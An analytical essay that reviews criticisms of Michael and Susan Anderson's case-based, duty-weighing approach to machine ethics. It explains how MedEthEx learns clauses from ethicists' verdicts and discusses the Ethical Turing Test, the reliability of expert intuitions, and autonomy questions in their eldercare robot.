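# Criticisms of Michael and Susan Anderson's Case-Based, Duty-Weighing Approach to Machine Ethics

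## How do the Andersons' systems turn ethicists' verdicts into a rule?

Machine ethics is a field of research that aims to make machines themselves behave in ethically acceptable ways, whereas computer ethics deals with how people use computers. Two founders of machine ethics are Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, who have published on the subject together since 2004. In *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview published by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), Michael Anderson recalled that they wanted to give evidence that a computer can represent ethics and calculate with it, at a time when most people considered the idea science fiction.

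The Andersons demonstrated their approach in a series of small programs. Jeremy implemented Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism as arithmetic, and W.D. implemented W. D. Ross's theory, which has several duties instead of Bentham's single principle. MedEthEx, a medical advisor, learned a rule from cases on which ethicists agreed. EthEl applies that rule to eldercare, deciding when to remind a patient to take medication and when to notify an overseer of a refusal. GenEth helps an ethicist build such a rule for any domain. The Andersons also put a learned principle into a toddler-sized humanoid robot. According to Discover Magazine, they conceived the robot for one task, making sure that older people at home take their medication. MedEthEx is the best example of the method because its published description includes every score and clause, and the later systems keep its form of rule.

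### From one principle to several duties

Bentham's hedonistic act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, with everyone affected counting equally. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how the program Jeremy applies this theory. For each action, the user lists the people affected and picks a rough level of pleasure or displeasure for each person and a rough likelihood. Jeremy turns the levels into numbers from 2 to −2 and the likelihoods into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, then multiplies the two for each person. For example, a very pleasurable result that is somewhat likely counts for 2 × 0.5 = 1. Jeremy adds up the products for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

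The Andersons thought a machine could do this arithmetic at least as well as a person, but they objected to the theory behind it. Anderson and colleagues set four requirements for any theory meant to guide action: it must not call the same act both right and wrong, it must have an answer for every dilemma, people must be able to follow it, and its answers must agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. Utilitarianism can meet the first three, but most ethicists think it fails the fourth, since it would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Anderson and Anderson (2011) note in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics* that it also ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only in ways that everyone could adopt, protects rights better, but critics say it ignores consequences.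 The Andersons also opposed ranking several duties in a fixed order. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson rejected Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics partly because the top duty in a ranking is absolute, and in her view no duty is absolute.

That view comes from Ross, who set it out in *The Right and the Good* (1930). A prima facie duty is an obligation that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. Ross suggested seven, and allowed that the list might change:

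- fidelity, or keeping promises
- reparation for wrongs one has done
- gratitude, or returning favours
- justice, or treating people as they deserve
- beneficence, or doing the most good
- nonmaleficence, or doing the least harm
- self-improvement

In this theory, doing good and avoiding harm are separate duties, and the duty not to harm is stronger. This accounts for the intuition that one may not kill one person to save five.

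Ross gave no procedure for cases in which the duties conflict. Anderson and Anderson (2009) give an example in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*. You have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today, but as you leave, a friend whose car has broken down calls to ask for a lift and reminds you that you owe her a favour. Fidelity supports cleaning the gutters, gratitude supports giving the lift, and beneficence supports both. Ross's advice, quoted in the university notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*, is to study the situation until one forms the "considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more incumbent. The Andersons found this useless for a machine and not much better for people, who may have no intuition about the case or may choose whichever duty suits their interests. They argue that without a procedure, Ross's theory can fail all four of their tests.

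The Andersons adapted a method that John Rawls described in 1951 for arriving at ethical principles, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A person generalises from intuitions about particular cases, tests the generalisation on further cases, and revises it where it clashes with intuition. The Andersons keep this process but have a machine-learning program do the generalising. They train it on dilemmas where duties conflict but ethicists agree on the answer.

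### MedEthEx, step by step

For a first trial, the Andersons wanted fewer duties than Ross's seven, so they turned to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), which has four: Ross's beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice, plus respect for autonomy. Like Ross's theory, it has no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. Medicine also appealed to them because biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do, and health workers usually know enough about a case to judge how strongly a duty bears on it.

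MedEthEx handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health worker recommended. The worker must either accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Much depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. To be fully autonomous, it must be based on sufficient understanding of the patient's condition and of what will probably happen without treatment. It must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from others or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear.

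Justice plays no part in this dilemma, which leaves three duties. Anderson and colleagues score both actions on each duty, on a scale from −2 to +2:

- **Nonmaleficence.** +2 means that the action will probably prevent severe harm to the patient, and +1 that it will prevent some harm. The scores −1 and −2 mean that it will probably lead to some harm, or to severe harm, that the health worker could have prevented.
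- **Beneficence.** +2 and +1 mean that the action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly or somewhat. The negative scores mean that the *other* action would have done so.
- **Respect for autonomy.** Trying again always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the health worker believes the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if she doesn't. The scores 0 and −2 never occur, because the dilemma always involves autonomy and never goes as far as forced treatment.

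On the first two duties, 0 means nothing is at stake. With three levels of possible harm, three of possible benefit and two of autonomy, the dilemma has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The team trained the program on four of them, taking the verdicts from the intuitions of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, in *Deciding for Others* (1989), and of the project's own ethicist.

In case 1, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. His reason is a long-standing religious belief that forbids medication. The decision is fully autonomous, so the health worker should accept it. In case 2, a patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a drug that could only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is less than fully autonomous, but so little is at stake that the health worker should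 still accept it.

In case 3, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again. She should also try again in case 4, where a patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a very large benign growth from his face. The growth has damaged his career and social life, and the doctor believes he is refusing because of depression.

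The table lists the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. The last column gives the duty differentials, which are, for each duty, the better action's score minus the other action's score.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic, religious belief | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Symptom relief, false rumour | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
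| 3. Chemotherapy, denial of illness | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Facial surgery, depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

A positive differential means that a duty favours the better action. Autonomy is the only such duty in case 1, and it prevails over the other two duties.

The program has to learn when one action is ethically preferable to another, a relation represented in the code as supersedes(Action1, Action2). The four cases above are its positive examples. The team made four negative examples by swapping the actions, which reverses the sign of every differential. In case 1, accepting is better than trying again, so the reversed differentials, +4, +4, −3, must not satisfy the relation.

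The learning method is inductive logic programming (ILP), which looks for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. MedEthEx builds one clause around each training case, and each clause sets a minimum for each of the three differentials. The minimums start as low as possible, and the program raises them only as far as it must to shut out the negative examples. Clause 2 shows the effect. Its minimum for nonmaleficence is −1, a single step above the −2 of case 3 with its actions swapped, and its minimum for beneficence is −3, a single step above the −4 of case 4 swapped. The result is that Action1 is preferable to Action2 if at least one of these clauses is true (Δ stands for Action1's score minus Action2's):

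1. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −4 and Δbeneficence ≥ −4 and Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −4 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
4. Δnonmaleficence ≥ −4 and Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

No differential can fall below −4, so a minimum of −4 is no restriction at all. Clause 1 therefore looks only at autonomy.

The Andersons call these four clauses a principle. Under it, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Clauses 3 and 4 give these two grounds for a challenge. Clauses 1 and 2 cover the refusals she should accept, which are the fully autonomous ones and those where no harm and at most a modest benefit is at stake. The Andersons believe nobody had stated this principle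 before, though they regard it as implicit in ethicists' judgments.

In case 3, the patient denies his cancer. With "try again" as Action1, the differentials are +2 for nonmaleficence, +2 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. Clauses 1 and 2 fail because they require autonomy differentials of at least 3 and −1, respectively. Clause 3 holds because nonmaleficence exceeds its minimum of 1, beneficence has no effective minimum, and autonomy exactly meets its minimum of −2. Trying again is therefore preferable. With "accept" as Action1, the differentials are −2, −2 and +2, and no clause holds.

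Anderson and Anderson describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds when the likely complications are not severe. The scores for harm and lost benefit are the same as in case 3, and only the autonomy score for accepting the refusal changes, from +1 to +2. The differentials for accepting are then −2, −2 and +3, so clause 1 applies and the verdict is the opposite of the one in case 3.

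A doctor who consults MedEthEx answers questions about the case, and the program converts her answers into duty levels and applies the clauses. She is free to ignore the advice.

### Why the rule has clauses and not weights

Each of MedEthEx's four clauses compares the differentials with their minimums one at a time, without adding them up. Several critics write as if MedEthEx used a simpler design that multiplies each duty's score by a fixed weight and adds the results. For example, Hooker and Kim (2018) say in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that one violation of autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to outweigh a benefit of 10,000.

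Anderson and colleagues considered linear weights and rejected them as not expressive enough to capture how the duties relate. They say this in only one sentence, but their training cases support it. If the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are *n*, *b* and *a*, the verdict in case 1 requires 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. The verdict in case 3 requires *n* + *b* > *a*, and so 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Together they imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is possible only if *a* is negative, and a negative weight would make respect for autonomy count against an action. But cases 2 and 4 require *a* > *b* and 2*b* > *a*, which both hold only if *a* and *b* are positive, so no set of weights fits all four verdicts.

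From case 3 (the cancer patient) to case 1 (the religious patient), the two differentials that favour treatment double from 2 to 4, while the autonomy differential rises only from 2 to 3. Any weighted sum that favours trying again for the cancer patient must therefore favour it even more for the religious patient. But the ethicists accept the religious patient's refusal, because they hold that a fully autonomous refusal must be accepted however great the harm to the patient. A clause that requires an autonomy differential of at least 3 expresses this directly.

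Another advantage of ILP is that the programmer does not have to assume how prima facie duties relate to one another, which nobody knew in advance. For instance, if one duty takes priority over a second and the second over a third, the first may or may not take priority over the third. ILP produces Horn clauses, which are simple if-then rules, and a computer can check that a set of them is consistent across all the cases. Background knowledge is easy to add. ILP also needs far fewer examples than statistical learning, according to the survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), which matters when every example has to be a dilemma that ethicists have already settled.

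MedEthEx started with three duties and a scale already defined, but GenEth (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) starts with neither. An ethicist enters cases one by one and names the ethically relevant features of each, and the program infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program flags a contradiction, which the ethicist must resolve by adding a feature or widening the range of scores. The program then learns a principle, again expressed as minimum duty differentials. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) extends the use of such a principle from advice to control. A machine compares all the actions open to it, sorts them by ethical preference, and carries out one from the top of the list.

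## Can agreement among ethicists tell a machine what is right?

The Andersons' programs learn from verdicts that ethicists share, so the method works only if ethicists agree and their shared verdicts deserve trust. In the GenEth paper, Anderson and Anderson reject the view that every value judgment is relative to a society or an individual, and that therefore no action is ethically correct. They maintain that ethicists agree on which features matter and what to do in many particular dilemmas. They expect agreement in many of the areas where autonomous machines are likely to work, partly because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat them than on how people should treat one another.

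The Andersons limit this claim by holding that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. GenEth can still help in those cases by showing whether the ethicists picked out different features, scored the same feature differently, or gave it a different weight.

It is easier to agree on cases than on theory. According to *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), the philosopher Ryan Tonkens has argued that the search for ethical machines is moot because people will never all agree on an ethical theory to program. The Andersons don't need agreement on a theory, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept, for different reasons, that a patient may refuse a drug that would only ease a few symptoms.

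### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth's principles, the Andersons devised an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for testing machine intelligence. An ethicist and the system face the same dilemmas, and the system passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding a patient to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment (the MedEthEx dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. In two of the driving cases, the car should take control from a driver who keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead of him, but not from one who is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital.

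The ethicists gave the system's answer 123 times out of 140, or about 88%. The five ethicists disagreed with it on 0, 3, 3, 4 and 7 questions. Each dilemma has two possible actions, so guessing would have produced about 50% agreement.

The 88% agreement figure is inflated because about 60% of the questions were training cases, which the principles were built to fit, and because the ethicist who never disagreed was the project's own. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 out of 112 answers, or about 85%.

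The Andersons also report that a majority of the five ethicists sided with the system on every question, and they take this as evidence of a consensus. All five agreed with the system on 17 of the 28 questions. The other 11 drew 17 dissenting answers, with never more than two on the same question, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five had one. The project's own ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split two against two on those six questions, and the system had a majority on them only because the project's ethicist was counted.

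The most contested domain was treatment reconsideration. This is awkward for MedEthEx, because the Andersons had started with medicine on the grounds that ethicists agree there more than elsewhere. They respond that nobody is likely to let a machine act alone in such a sensitive domain, and that agreement was clearer in the three domains better suited to autonomous machines. They may be right about where to deploy machines, but the medical cases remain contested.

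The test is decent evidence that GenEth's principles usually give the same answer as a few outside ethicists. Five people are too few to represent ethicists in general, and matching their answers cannot show that the answers are right. The Andersons believe they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. Some of the dissenters may have misread a question, but if rewording it changes an ethicist's verdict, we still need to ask which wording produced the better verdict.

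### How reliable are ethicists' intuitions?

The Andersons trust ethicists because they regard ethics as a field of expertise like any other. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson said people overlook this because they make ethical decisions every day. He called most people's intuitive approach to these decisions "riddled with partiality and inconsistency".

Hooker and Kim doubt that ethicists do much better. They say that an intuition may have a place in ethical reasoning but is not an argument, and that experiments have found people's moral intuitions shift with morally irrelevant circumstances. They expect the Andersons to answer that their systems rely on professionals, and reply that professionals' intuitions do not differ significantly from ordinary people's.

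For this last claim they cite a 2016 review by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review is about how well ethicists' behaviour matches their ethical beliefs, not about their intuitions. They argue that people often use intuitions to guide behaviour, so poor behaviour suggests poor intuitions. This inference is weak, because an ethicist may correctly judge that she ought to give more to charity without doing so.

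More direct evidence comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), who in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* gave hypothetical cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The cases involved well-known puzzles, such as whether causing harm is worse than allowing it and whether luck affects how much blame a person deserves. The order changed all three groups' verdicts by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

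Their second experiment tested the effects of framing as well as order. Schwitzgebel reports in a blog post, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014), that he and Cushman recruited hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one, and two cases modelled on the "Asian disease" problem, which describes the same outcomes either as lives saved or as deaths. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found the philosophers no less susceptible to order and wording than the others. Making the philosophers wait and think about other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. Schwitzgebel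 and Cushman also found that the effects were no smaller among those who said they were experts on the issues in question.

These results count against the expertise defence, the argument that findings about ordinary people's intuitions don't carry over to trained philosophers. Tobia and colleagues say the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better, meaning less influenced by irrelevant factors. They describe the evidence against this as limited, though they wrote before the second experiment.

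It is unclear how much of this applies to the Andersons' cases. Trolley problems are famous because people disagree about them, and the Andersons exclude dilemmas of that kind. The order of cases probably matters most when a person finds a case hard to decide. Changing it seems unlikely to persuade many ethicists that a doctor should keep pressing a patient to take a drug for minor symptoms. But the outside ethicists split evenly on some questions in the Ethical Turing Test, which suggests that some of the Andersons' cases are hard to decide too.

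The critics do not raise the possibility that ethicists could agree because they share a bias. If several ethicists read a case in the same words and after the same preceding cases, any bias from wording or order will tend to push them all in the same direction, and the result will look like consensus. Asking more ethicists would not reveal this bias unless the wording and order varied, and the Andersons report no such variation in their test. GenEth's check for contradictions offers only partial protection, since it misses a biased verdict that contradicts no other verdict. Even when the program flags a contradiction, the ethicist may resolve it in a way that keeps the biased verdict.

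Hooker and Kim also compare machine ethics with autonomous vehicles. They argue that since engineers build those vehicles largely because human error causes accidents, it would be odd to build machine ethics on unreliable human intuitions. The comparison is loose, because drivers make mistakes when they are tired or distracted, whereas an ethicist can take a week over a training case. A program then applies the ethicist's verdict in the same way every time, which Michael Anderson counts among the main benefits of machine ethics. But if that verdict is mistaken, the program repeats the mistake in every case the resulting clause covers.

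Hooker and Kim themselves propose deriving rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons. A person's reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with those reasons acts the same way. For example, someone who steals a watch because he can get away with it fails this test, since shops would lock up their watches if everyone did the same.

This probably does not remove the need for judgment. Hooker and Kim discuss an ambulance driver who uses his siren to reach an appointment with his boss on time. If his reason is that he is late for his boss in heavy traffic, he passes the test, because few drivers are ever in that situation. If his reason is that it is important to be on time, he fails. Hooker and Kim say the second reason is the true one, because he would use the siren for other urgent errands. That is plausible, but somebody has to decide which reason is true before applying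 the test.

### Do "needed exceptions" beg the question?

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, object to using intuition to choose the theory. The Andersons prefer Ross's duties to theories with a single absolute principle partly because Ross's theory "allows for needed exceptions", such as not killing one person to save five. They treat these exceptions as data that a theory has to fit, but Lucas and Comstock, who favour a form of utilitarianism, ask how anyone knows that the exceptions are needed. People commonly make them in everyday judgments, but whether they are right to do so is an open question that an ethical theory ought to answer.

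The same complaint applies to the Andersons' fourth requirement for a theory, that its answers agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. A utilitarian who thinks some of those intuitions are mistaken will reject the requirement, and so will not accept that utilitarianism fails it.

As an argument against utilitarianism, then, the appeal to needed exceptions assumes what it should prove. But Lucas and Comstock can't consistently reject intuitions altogether, and they don't try to. They agree that a moral theory should begin with considered judgments ("Where else, one might ask, could one begin?"), and the imaginary program they propose as a rival to EthEl also starts from the values of experts. They object to giving intuitions a permanent veto. In their program, later calculations about welfare may override the initial intuitions, perhaps so often that the duties disappear.

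Rawls's reflective equilibrium also allows a good principle to overturn an intuition. The Andersons' implementation leaves little room for this, because ILP always revises the principle to fit the training verdicts. The procedure prompts ethicists to review a verdict only when it contradicts another, though an ethicist may still decide, after seeing the finished principle, that one of her original verdicts was wrong. Lucas and Comstock are right that the method treats intuition as final, even if they have not shown that a utilitarian calculation should be final instead.

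### The dispute over *Moral Machines*

The Andersons first had to defend the consensus claim in print in 2008, after Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen discussed their work in the book *Moral Machines*. Wallach and Allen were sceptical of the top-down approach of programming an ethical theory into a machine. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes their conclusion that reducing ethics to a consistent principle or set of laws is "suspect", given the complexity of people's intuitions.

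A reply, *For the record* (2008), appeared on the Moral Machines blog on 23 November. Its writer calls the research "our work" and refers to Susan Anderson in the third person, so it was probably Michael Anderson, writing for both. He makes four complaints:

- On page 97, Wallach and Allen dismiss Susan Anderson's view by using "principles" in two senses. Beauchamp and Childress's principles do give conflicting advice, but that is because they are prima facie duties. What she says ethicists' agreement can supply is a *decision* principle, which settles the conflicts.
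- The book wrongly has MedEthEx adopting Ross's duties. It uses Beauchamp and Childress's, and respect for autonomy was never on Ross's list.
- Page 127 describes MedEthEx as using "an inductive logic system based on the Prolog programming language". ILP is a learning technique and is not tied to any language.
- Wallach and Allen do not understand the Andersons' newer approach, which is far from top-down because it assumes no particular features or duties in advance.

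Wallach replied in a comment that none of this was misrepresentation, since a book covering a whole field could not do justice to every project. He conceded the last point, saying he had never seen anything written about the newer approach and had only heard about it briefly over lunch. He also thought Susan Anderson was more optimistic than he and Allen were about how far one could get solely by implementing an ethical theory in a computer.

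MedEthEx's published description confirms the second complaint, and the third is a technicality. The first matters most, since objecting that the duties conflict misses the purpose of the system.

The defence in *For the record* is less convincing on how far agreement extends. It says bioethicists agree, for example, that autonomy should prevail when a competent adult refuses a beneficial treatment, while preventing harm and doing good matter more when the patient is incompetent. But MedEthEx deals with patients who fall between these two clear cases, competent adults whose refusals may not be fully autonomous, such as the cancer patient who denies his illness. The reply also makes the more basic argument that if ethicists agreed on no cases at all, "there is no ethics to be programmed into, or learned by, a machine." The Andersons' method does need such agreement, but that need isn't evidence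 of how much agreement there is.

### When a machine cannot avoid choosing

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins question every reason that researchers give for building machines with moral reasoning. One reason is that machines could reason better than people. They reply that judging this would require a standard of moral truth, and every account of how people come to know moral truths faces serious objections. A machine's consistency is a benefit only if people know the moral truths in advance. Yet advocates also say that machines need ethics because nobody can predict what situations they will meet. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of a car that drives off a cliff, killing its passenger, to save five people in another car, which not everyone would call the right decision. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

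The Andersons answered in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), a joint paper by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues. They call it unfair to reject the whole field because of a few extreme dilemmas, since most ethical decisions are not about life and death. Their eldercare robot, for instance, continually has to weigh reminding a patient about medication against leaving her alone, or offering help against charging its own battery. Where ethicists do not agree on how a machine should behave in some domain, the Andersons think people should keep humans in the loop rather than let machines act autonomously.

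This deals with the case of the car on the cliff, at least for a machine that will never drive. But everyday cases can also divide ethicists, as the joint paper shows. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked what a care robot should do when an older person at home requests a fourth glass of wine. The Andersons would have the robot call the doctor and withhold the wine if the doctor had left instructions to do so. Erica Neely thinks a robot that looks after the person's health should probably refuse, but one that merely fetches things should bring the wine, and in palliative care the harm to health might not matter. Adam Poulsen would design the robot to put wellbeing ahead of pleasure. They differ partly because each adds different facts to the story. Even so, it is hard to find a settled verdict here for a program to learn from.

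Hooker and Kim's objection about unavoidable choices is harder to answer. They say the Andersons' rule leaves a machine with no way to choose when ethicists disagree, even though "not making a choice is itself a choice".

The rule does have an answer if it is read as a rule about deployment. A machine kept out of a hospital ward faces no dilemmas there, and people make the decisions as they did before. This is sensible where competent people are available, but the Andersons point out that often they are not. In the joint paper, they defend eldercare robots on the ground that there are too few carers, and say it is ethically better to build such machines than not to, provided they behave ethically. So keeping a robot out of someone's home can leave that person without enough care, and ethicists could disagree about whether to accept that.

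The rule gives less guidance once a machine is at work. Ethicists who agree on most cases in a domain will still disagree on some, and a robot may not recognise the disputed ones. It also can't always avoid taking a side by passing the decision to a person, because bringing in a person is itself one of the actions that the principle has to cover. In an eldercare example that Hooker and Kim take from the Andersons, a patient refuses medication that would only make her a little more comfortable, and the correct action is not to notify the overseer, because notifying would violate her autonomy.

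On Michael and Susan Anderson's view, a machine that waits has still made a choice. In the GenEth paper, they say that even staying awake instead of going to sleep is an ethical choice for a machine, since it uses energy and shortens the machine's life. Susan Anderson said in the 2021 interview that a machine's learned principle should cover all of its actions, however trivial. Fabio Fossa, a contributor to the joint paper by Poulsen and colleagues, considers programming machines to freeze whenever a situation calls for moral evaluation. He objects that they would no longer be autonomous, and that in driving, for example, events may move too fast for a person to take over.

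In an interview (Anderson and colleagues), Michael Anderson was asked whether a machine might get stuck between two conflicting duties. He said that if the duties are so closely tied, it can simply choose either. That works when the two actions are about equally good. Disagreement among ethicists is often different, because each side may think that its own answer is clearly right and the other clearly wrong. A machine that ran out of time and picked at random would then have a fifty per cent chance of doing what half of the experts consider a serious wrong.

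Susan Anderson has since relaxed the rule for driverless cars. She and Michael had long held that machines should not act autonomously where lives are at stake, because such decisions are controversial. In the same interview, she said that everyone agrees on causing the least harm, and that she expects driverless cars to kill fewer people than human drivers do. For the dilemmas that remain, she would let the public say what the cars should do and adopt the majority's view, probably society by society. She considers this consistent with her earlier position, since humans would still make the life-and-death decisions by setting the rules in advance. But the cars would be acting on questions that ethicists have not settled, and the answers would come from people whom the Andersons do not regard as experts.

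## Can scored duties protect an older person's autonomy?

The Andersons first let a machine act on a learned principle in eldercare, where patients are often competent adults with their own opinions about their medication. They presented the system, EthEl, in *ETHEL* (Anderson and Anderson, 2008), a paper for a symposium on AI in eldercare. When a patient has not taken her medication, EthEl decides whether to remind her or wait. If she refuses to take it, EthEl decides whether to notify the overseer, typically a doctor.

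In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* (2010), the Andersons explain how their humanoid robot makes these choices. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the drug could do, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot uses these inputs to score three duties: preventing harm, securing the benefit and respecting autonomy. The scores change as time passes, and the robot issues a reminder once its principle favours reminding over waiting. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

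*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives the robot six actions and seven duties. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports on a simulated and a real version. The table shows the 2017 scores for one moment in the robot's day.

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
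| Stay ready | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Avoid harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Avoid non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the robot reminds the patient, which is the only action that keeps a commitment. Reminding her does not lower the autonomy score, warning her lowers it by one point, and notifying the overseer lowers it by two.

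### Does telling the doctor violate autonomy?

The critics' main test case is the patient who declines a medicine that would only make her a little more comfortable. Hooker and Kim reconstruct the scores, in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, as (0, +1, −2) for notifying and (0, −1, +2) for not notifying. The differentials in favour of not notifying are therefore 0, −2 and +4. MedEthEx's clauses favour not notifying, because an autonomy differential of 3 or more is enough by itself. They would also favour it if her refusal were less than fully autonomous and the autonomy differential were only 2, because too little is at stake to justify telling anyone. The differentials in that case would match those of the patient who believed a false rumour about a drug for minor symptoms.

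Hooker and Kim deny that notifying reduces autonomy. They looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for a justification of the claim that it does, but found only that Buchanan and Brock believed it. In Hooker and Kim's own theory, people act on plans of the form "if these reasons apply, I will do this", and violating someone's autonomy means interfering with such a plan. If you drag a woman back from an empty street, you interfere with her plan to cross when no cars are coming, but you don't interfere with it if you drag her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed, because her plan never covered that situation.

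A patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but Hooker and Kim say this preference is not a plan, and an email to the overseer doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. They also assume that notifying the overseer does more good than staying silent. Their principles therefore imply that the robot should notify the overseer, which is the opposite of the Andersons' verdict.

They then suppose that the institution withdraws certain privileges from patients who skip their medication. Notifying a supervisor of a missed dose now interferes with what a patient may plan to do, so they add the condition that the patient has given informed consent to it. A patient who has consented can still plan to take her medicine and enjoy her privileges, but she can't rationally plan to skip it and keep them. Without consent, the policy is unethical if any patient plans to skip her medicine and keep her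 privileges. Staff must make sure that the patient understands the consequences, perhaps by talking them through with her instead of handing her papers, and she must have realistic alternatives to consenting.

The consent rule clearly improves on EthEl, which takes its instructions from the overseer and never asks the patient whether she minds being reported. But a preference can be hard to distinguish from a plan. Suppose she means to stop the drug for a week, see how she feels, and raise it herself at her next appointment. An email to her doctor this afternoon would spoil that plan. So whether notifying violates her autonomy depends on what she intended, and the robot doesn't have that information. She may also have few realistic alternatives where there are too few human carers.

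Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) side with the Andersons on notification. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, they simulate a robot that reminds a resident to take her medicine and scores its options for autonomy from −1 to 1. The robot scores 1 for obeying her and −1 for physically restraining her. Reporting a missed dose at once scores −0.7, the same as disobeying her, while only recording it scores +0.5. But a care worker reads the records several times a week and will learn of the missed dose either way, so the robot gains 1.2 points for a delay of perhaps a day or two. The delay may have some value, since it gives the resident time to change her mind, but Ramanayake and Nallur simply stipulate the size of the gap. They also stipulate the penalty for nagging, which gives a seventh follow-up reminder the same score as a report.

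Two ethicists rated the robot's behaviour from 1 to 5. In one case, the resident had missed two doses of a medicine of medium importance, such as a blood pressure drug, and a robot tuned to favour autonomy alerted the care worker anyway. One ethicist rated this 5. The other rated it 3, explaining that such a robot should have put the resident's autonomy first, even against expert opinion.

### One manager and ten thousand shareholders

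Hooker and Kim also argue that the Andersons' treatment of autonomy works only when the patient is the sole beneficiary. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison for fraud, because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price. If 10,000 people benefit, they say, the system must score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to avoid endorsing the plan, but if there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. They see no reason why the value of her autonomy should depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

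This misdescribes the published method. MedEthEx does not add scores across duties, and no amount of benefit can override a fully autonomous refusal. The example also relies on autonomy alone to rule out framing an innocent woman, although framing her is unjust and does her severe harm, and Ross lists duties against both.

But the number of people affected does enter the method earlier, when the duties are scored, and there Hooker and Kim's worry is sound even though their arithmetic is wrong. Anderson and colleagues say they combine an effect's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level for each duty. The benefit to the 10,000 shareholders would thus score at most +2 for beneficence, and perhaps a benefit to fifty would too. In a harder version of the story, the company will collapse and thousands of pensioners will lose their savings unless the manager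 goes to prison. Her ruin and their losses both fall under nonmaleficence, so whoever enters the scores has to weigh them against each other before any clause applies, which is the kind of sum the Andersons left utilitarianism to avoid.

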